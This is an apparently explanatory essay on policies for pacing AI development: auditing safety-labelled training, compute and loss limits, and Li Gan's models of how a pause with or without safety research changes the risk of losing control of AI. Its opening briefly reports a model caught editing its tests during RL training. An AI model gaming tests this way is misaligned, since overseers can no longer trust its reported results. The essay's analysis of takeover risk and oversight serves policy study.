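In the log, the run against reward hacking is an RL job on programming tasks with an unusually strict grader. An evaluator could learn that the team asked for the run after catching the model editing its tests, or that a product team wanted higher programming scores and added the safety label later. The evaluator could also see when the run stopped. If cheating fell to almost nothing in the first week and the company continued for another month while programming scores rose, the original purpose would not explain the extra month.

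Evaluators could also make the random sample much more useful. If one person spent a working day on each of 30 sampled projects, checking a fortnight's disclosure would take three people. Unlike members of the public, they could ask follow-up questions about a suspiciously vague description. They could also check what happened to the findings after a project ended.

However, an evaluator who knows a project's purpose may still not know its effect on capabilities. An evaluator might correctly conclude that OpenAI's memory training was an honest attempt to make an agent safer, but the training would still have improved a generally useful ability. Embedded evaluators are therefore better at catching capability research relabelled as safety work than at measuring how much real safety work adds to capabilities. To measure that, they would need experiments, such as testing the model on ordinary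 tasks before and after the training.

Research may also move too fast for auditors to follow. Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that if AI systems rapidly build their successors, even embedded evaluators may struggle to understand whether things are proceeding safely. An agent could design and run an experiment overnight that would take a person a month to plan. Evaluators could use their own AI systems to keep up, but they would then depend on those systems to judge research done by very similar ones.

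The auditor's independence is a more ordinary problem. Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily, and a company that lets evaluators in can narrow their access if they become inconvenient. A legal right of access would help. Involving several organisations would also help, because a company would find it harder to win them all over.

### Criticism of compute limits

Leicht also criticises limits on the compute spent on making AI better. He thinks they are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they "seem fairly easy to game". He would also prepare safety standards and direct limits on the speed of progress, and combine all three in sequence.

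Larsen and Dean partly agree, since they consider their own basic method too weak and rely on extra measures to reduce the error. Their colleague Lifland adds that other kinds of pacing face much the same problem. If a government required approval before each large training run, it would still need to know that no company was conducting one in secret. If it stopped companies from using new models for research, it would have to check every internal workload for those models and make sure that no company was getting another firm to do the research for it.

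Lifland's point therefore also applies to the restriction on internal use that Evan Hubinger prefers. Such a restriction avoids classifying training runs by purpose, at least if it has no exceptions. The AI Futures Project would ideally let companies use new models for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exceptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. With a safety exception, the auditor would have to judge the purpose of a researcher's request to a model instead of the purpose of a training run. That might well be harder, because there are far more requests than runs.

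Another objection is that compute may be the wrong thing to limit. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's AI research had sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. If so, a company with very good AI researchers might make rapid progress on a small share of its compute. Tadepalli answers that as a company's researchers become more productive, it will want more compute to test their ideas. After accounting for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. On his analysis, limits on research compute would restrict something progress depends on heavily.

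Auditors may be able to avoid the question of purpose by measuring the models instead. Companies could report pre-training loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text and is often expressed as perplexity. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives it 25% has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

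Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on the RL stage, where models learn to be honest and harmless but also to write code and solve science problems. A limit on loss would therefore let developers do safety training after pre-training without an auditor having to ask about its purpose, but it would equally let them make the model a much better programmer. Developers could even try alignment pretraining, as long as the resulting model predicted text no better than the limit allowed.

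Tests of what finished models can do would detect that improvement. The AI Futures Project suggests that governments track a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, partly with private tests that companies cannot train for, and tighten the limits on compute if models improve too fast. If a company's models kept improving quickly while it reported almost no capability research, an auditor would have an obvious reason to examine its exempted work. But the auditor could not tell from the scores which project was responsible, and would learn of the improvement only after it had happened.

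Officials may not have time to perfect any of this. Leicht expects politicians who become alarmed about the speed of AI to ask for a clever way to slow it down, and to use a blunt one if no clever one is ready. One of his examples of a blunt approach is the all-inference rule, which would stop safety training along with all other training.

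## How much safety work during a pause is worth

If officials fell back on the all-inference rule, the loss would depend on what safety researchers could have achieved during the pause. In Carlsmith's comparison of waiting with building now, that progress accounts for most of *r*, the amount by which a year of waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published two models in the autumn of 2026 that estimate the effect of safety work. The first directly compares an all-inference pause with one in which safety work continues.

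### Hazard and safety knowledge

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) covers the same 18 months of full-speed development as the AI Futures Project's example of a risk limit. In its model, a company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

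Gan measures danger by the monthly hazard, which is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard *H* corresponds to a probability of

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*).

A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe. At full speed, the company's total hazard is 1.386, which gives a 75% chance. Doubling that hazard would raise the chance to 94%.

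Some of the hazard comes from having a capable model in use and builds up every month, even during a pause. The rest, which a pause stops, comes from training stronger models and depends on how much capability the company gains.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−*S*). With the usual 5% of computing power, a month's research removes 8.3% of the hazard still to come. More computing power speeds up learning, but with diminishing returns. If *s* is the share that goes to safety, the speed of learning compared with usual is

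½ + ½√(*s* / 5%).

The first half is knowledge that takes no extra computing power to gain, such as what a company learns by studying models already in use.

### Two ways to spend a twelve-month pause

In Gan's all-inference pause, customers get all the computing power and the company learns about safety at half the usual speed. In the pause with safety work, customers keep their 45% and safety research gets the 50% that capability research was using. That brings safety research to 55%, and the company learns about safety at 2.16 times the usual speed. Gan starts each pause when it does the most good, at month 1.5 for the pause with safety work and at month 10 for the all-inference pause.

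Both pauses delay the next gain in capability by almost exactly 12 months. The company then catches up somewhat, because it has more computing power than when it stopped. By Gan's formulas, the final model arrives about 5.7 months late after the pause with safety work and about 8.5 months late after the all-inference pause, a difference that comes from the starting dates.

The all-inference pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 63%, while the pause with safety work lowers it to about 20%.

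Counting months of ordinary safety learning shows why. Without a pause, the company has done 18 months by the time it reaches the final model. It has done about 20.5 with the all-inference pause and nearly 38 with the other pause. An all-inference pause at the very start would leave it with about 17, less than with no pause, because it would learn at half speed for a year and then rush through the rest of development.

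The all-inference pause would keep about 3.6 points of its benefit even if safety research achieved nothing, because the company would spend less time at the dangerous later stages. That benefit depends on Gan's assumption that the danger of training rises only in proportion to its speed. If catching up quickly were more dangerous than that, the pause could make things worse.

Gan repeated the comparison for other kinds of safety research, keeping the full-speed risk at 75%. The table shows how many percentage points each kind takes off the chance of catastrophe.

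| Safety research | All-inference pause | Pause with safety work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.3 | 54.8 | 42.5 |
| Half as productive | 8.2 | 35.0 | 26.8 |
| A quarter as productive | 6.4 | 20.8 | 14.4 |
| Half of its knowledge no longer applies to the final model | 9.5 | 41.9 | 32.4 |
| A fifth of safety computing power also advances capability | 12.3 | 48.7 | 36.4 |

The last column shows the value of safety work during the pause. A safety exemption for training would be worth less, because Gan counts interpretability and testing as safety research, and neither needs an exemption from a pause on training. Few people who want an exemption propose giving safety more than half of a company's computing power, which also lowers its value. On the other hand, Gan may overestimate how much researchers would learn during the all-inference pause. They probably would not keep learning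 at half speed if they could not run any experiments on the company's computers.

Safety work matters most in a late pause, because by then the company has a dangerous model in use and every month of waiting adds risk. A 12-month pause that began after month 12.8 would raise the chance of catastrophe if nobody learned anything during it. Under the same assumption, one that began in month 15 would raise it by nearly 8 percentage points.

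### Six months and twelve months of safety research

If the company put all its computing power into safety research, it would learn at 2.74 times the usual speed, and the hazard would halve every 2.9 months. Six months of research would leave 24% of the later hazard, and twelve months would leave 6%. With a full-speed hazard of 1.386, the chance of catastrophe would be 29% after six months of research and 8% after twelve.

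At half the assumed productivity, each halving takes about 5.9 months. Six months then leaves 49% of the hazard and twelve months leaves 24%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 50% or 29%. (These figures leave out the small hazard during the research itself.)

Gan uses this rate to ask whether a government could promise both a limit on monthly hazard and a delay of no more than 12 months. His limit is about 1.6% per company per month, close to the 1% in the AI Futures Project's example. Researchers would have to cut the final model's hazard by a factor of 57, or 5.8 halvings, to meet this limit. At the assumed productivity, this would take at least 17.2 months, and the company has 30 months. At half that productivity, it would take more than 34 months, so the government could not keep both promises under any rule.

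One policy that can keep them begins with a year in which the company does only safety research. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can then repeat its original development schedule with 12.5% of its computers instead of 50%, and use all the rest for safety. This leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity. If safety's share of the computers returns to its usual 5% after the first year, the chance is 9%. Under the safer version, customers get no service for 30 months.

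### Reserving computing power in advance

In the second paper, Gan considers pacing, in which capability research continues, and asks where extra computing power for safety should come from. If customers give up 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, safety's share of computing power can rise from 5% to about 15%. That lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. For the same loss to customers, the company could instead give safety more than a third of its computing power at the start and return to 5% about halfway through the gain in capability. The chance then falls to 51%, because safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger.

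A government might hesitate to reserve computing power for safety research before it knows how productive that research is. To estimate how much would be lost by deciding early, Gan considered 13 possible versions of safety research. For each one, he compared a fixed division of computing power chosen in advance with the best fixed division for someone who knew that version was true.

In the ten versions where safety work has no effect on capability, choosing early how to divide the computers adds at most 0.28 percentage points of risk. The productivity of safety work strongly affects how much risk remains, but it hardly changes the best division. A government that had chosen pacing could therefore set the share of computers for safety work without waiting for better evidence.

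The other three versions include spillover, meaning that safety work also makes models more capable. With the same 11.5% limit, the early choice can then leave the chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 points higher than a choice made knowing about the spillover. The safety share is still useful with spillover. In the simplest spillover case, the fixed division leaves a 58.7% chance of catastrophe, compared with 58.1% without spillover. The loss is mostly a missed opportunity, because customers lose less from safety work that also speeds up development, and a government that had known about the spillover could have chosen more of it.

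These results cover only fixed divisions, and Gan never lowers the productivity of safety research below a quarter of its baseline. In the worst combination of low productivity, fading knowledge and spillover, even a well-chosen fixed division leaves a 98% chance of catastrophe.

### Spillover during a pause

Faster development may be welcome to customers under pacing, but in a pause it defeats the purpose. Gan assumes that five units of computing power spent on safety advance capability as much as one unit spent on capability research. The AI Futures Project assumed the same ratio for its 25% minimum. If *x* is the share for capability research and *s* the share for safety, the pace of capability research compared with full speed is

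√((*x* + 0.2*s*) / (50% + 0.2 × 5%)).

In a pause, *x* is zero. The table applies Gan's formulas to 12-month pauses with different safety shares.

| Computing power for safety | Speed of safety learning | Later hazard remaining | Pace of capability research with spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 60% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.0 | 36% | 14% |
| 25% | 1.6 | 19% | 31% |
| 55% | 2.2 | 11% | 46% |

If safety work got 55% of computing power, capability research would continue at nearly half its normal pace, which most people would not call a pause. A much smaller exemption would keep much of the benefit. The first 5% of computing power doubles the speed of safety learning, while going from 25% to 55% raises it by only a third. Much of this pattern comes from the square roots, which are a guess about how research responds to computing power. The 14% in the second row looks high for such a small exemption,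 but there is no good evidence for a different figure.

In Gan's comparison of the two pauses, spillover lowers the value of safety work from 42.5 points to 36.4. He adjusted the pause so that it still delayed development by 12 months, which a real pause with a fixed end date would not do. The result would also be much worse if safety work advanced capability more, relative to capability research. If the two advanced it equally, moving computers from capability research to safety work would not slow development at all.

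Assuming a single ratio for all safety work is crude. Refusal training usually makes a model slightly less capable, so its spillover may be close to zero, while the spillover from training an agent to remember instructions could be well above one fifth. An exemption's overall ratio would depend on which kinds of work it allowed.

### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard. He chose a value for this productivity by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's example, in which a government limit on risk lowers the chance of AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. He treated the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause with ordinary safety research and no growth in computing power, and set the productivity to produce that result.

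The model's assumptions therefore largely determined its conclusion that a year of safety work is very valuable. The forecasters were also judging a policy other than a pause. The productivity would be about 30% lower if Gan's 12-month pause reduced the risk to 50% instead of 40%, and about 36% higher if it reduced the risk to 30%.

The starting risk is just as uncertain. Gan notes that a group of professional forecasters put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10% for similar outcomes. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the all-inference pause would leave a risk of about 18% and the pause with safety work about 5%, so the safety work would lower the risk by 14 points rather than 42. If the full-speed risk is 10%, the safety work would lower it by between 5 and 6 points.

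The steady halving may be the most doubtful assumption. The baseline assumes that each month of research removes the same fraction of the remaining danger, and that what researchers learn from today's models applies fully to much stronger ones. Researchers could instead solve the easy problems quickly and then get stuck. They could also make little progress until somebody has an important new idea, in which case a 12-month pause might be worth almost nothing.

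### A year or two, or many years

Amodei expects an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. He calls the companies' plans for using AI this way "nebulous".

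They address different goals. Cutting the chance of losing control of AI from 75% to 40% would be a large reduction, and the AI Futures Project's example suggests a limited slowdown could achieve it. But a 40% chance is still far from very small.

Gan's formula for a pause gives a rough idea of how the two expectations depend on productivity. If researchers learn at a rate *m* for *δ* months and development then resumes at its old pace, the total hazard is

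*H* = 1.386 e^(−*mδ*) + 0.00235 (1 − e^(−*mδ*)) / *m*.

The first term is the danger of later development, reduced by what researchers have learned. The second is the danger of keeping the current model in use during the pause. If 55% of computing power goes to safety and productivity is what Gan assumes, *m* is about 0.186 a month. The table shows the remaining chance of catastrophe.

| Productivity of safety research | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
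|---|---|---|---|
| As Gan assumes | 15% | 3% | 1% |
| Half | 38% | 16% | 3% |
| A quarter | 56% | 39% | 12% |
| A tenth | 68% | 61% | 42% |

(The first figure is lower than the 20% given earlier because the company does not rush to catch up after the pause.)

At a quarter of the assumed productivity, both expectations could be right, because two years would nearly halve the risk and even five would not make it very small. At the full assumed productivity, two years would leave only 3%, which is hard to reconcile with Lifland's view that many years are needed. Gan's productivity figure is probably higher than the AI Futures Project believes, even though he took it from the group's example. Or the group may expect progress to slow as the easier problems run out, which a constant rate would not reflect.

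Amodei's case also depends on when the work is done, since he thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023. Gan tested whether it is better to wait for stronger models before pausing, by letting the productivity of safety research triple over the 18 months. An immediate pause was still best, because waiting gives no protection against the early dangers. Waiting helped noticeably only if half of the early knowledge also stopped applying to later models. In that case, the best time to pause was about month 9, and the gain over pausing immediately was only 3 points.

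If China needs only about a year to catch up, as the AI Futures Project estimates, only the first column of the table is available to the United States if it acts alone. That is one reason Lifland wants an international agreement. In that column, the remaining risk ranges from 15% to 68%, depending on the productivity of safety work, which nobody has measured. Gan argues that measuring it should be a priority, because a government that could rule out the lower productivity values could promise a safe result within a limited delay, and at a much lower cost to customers.
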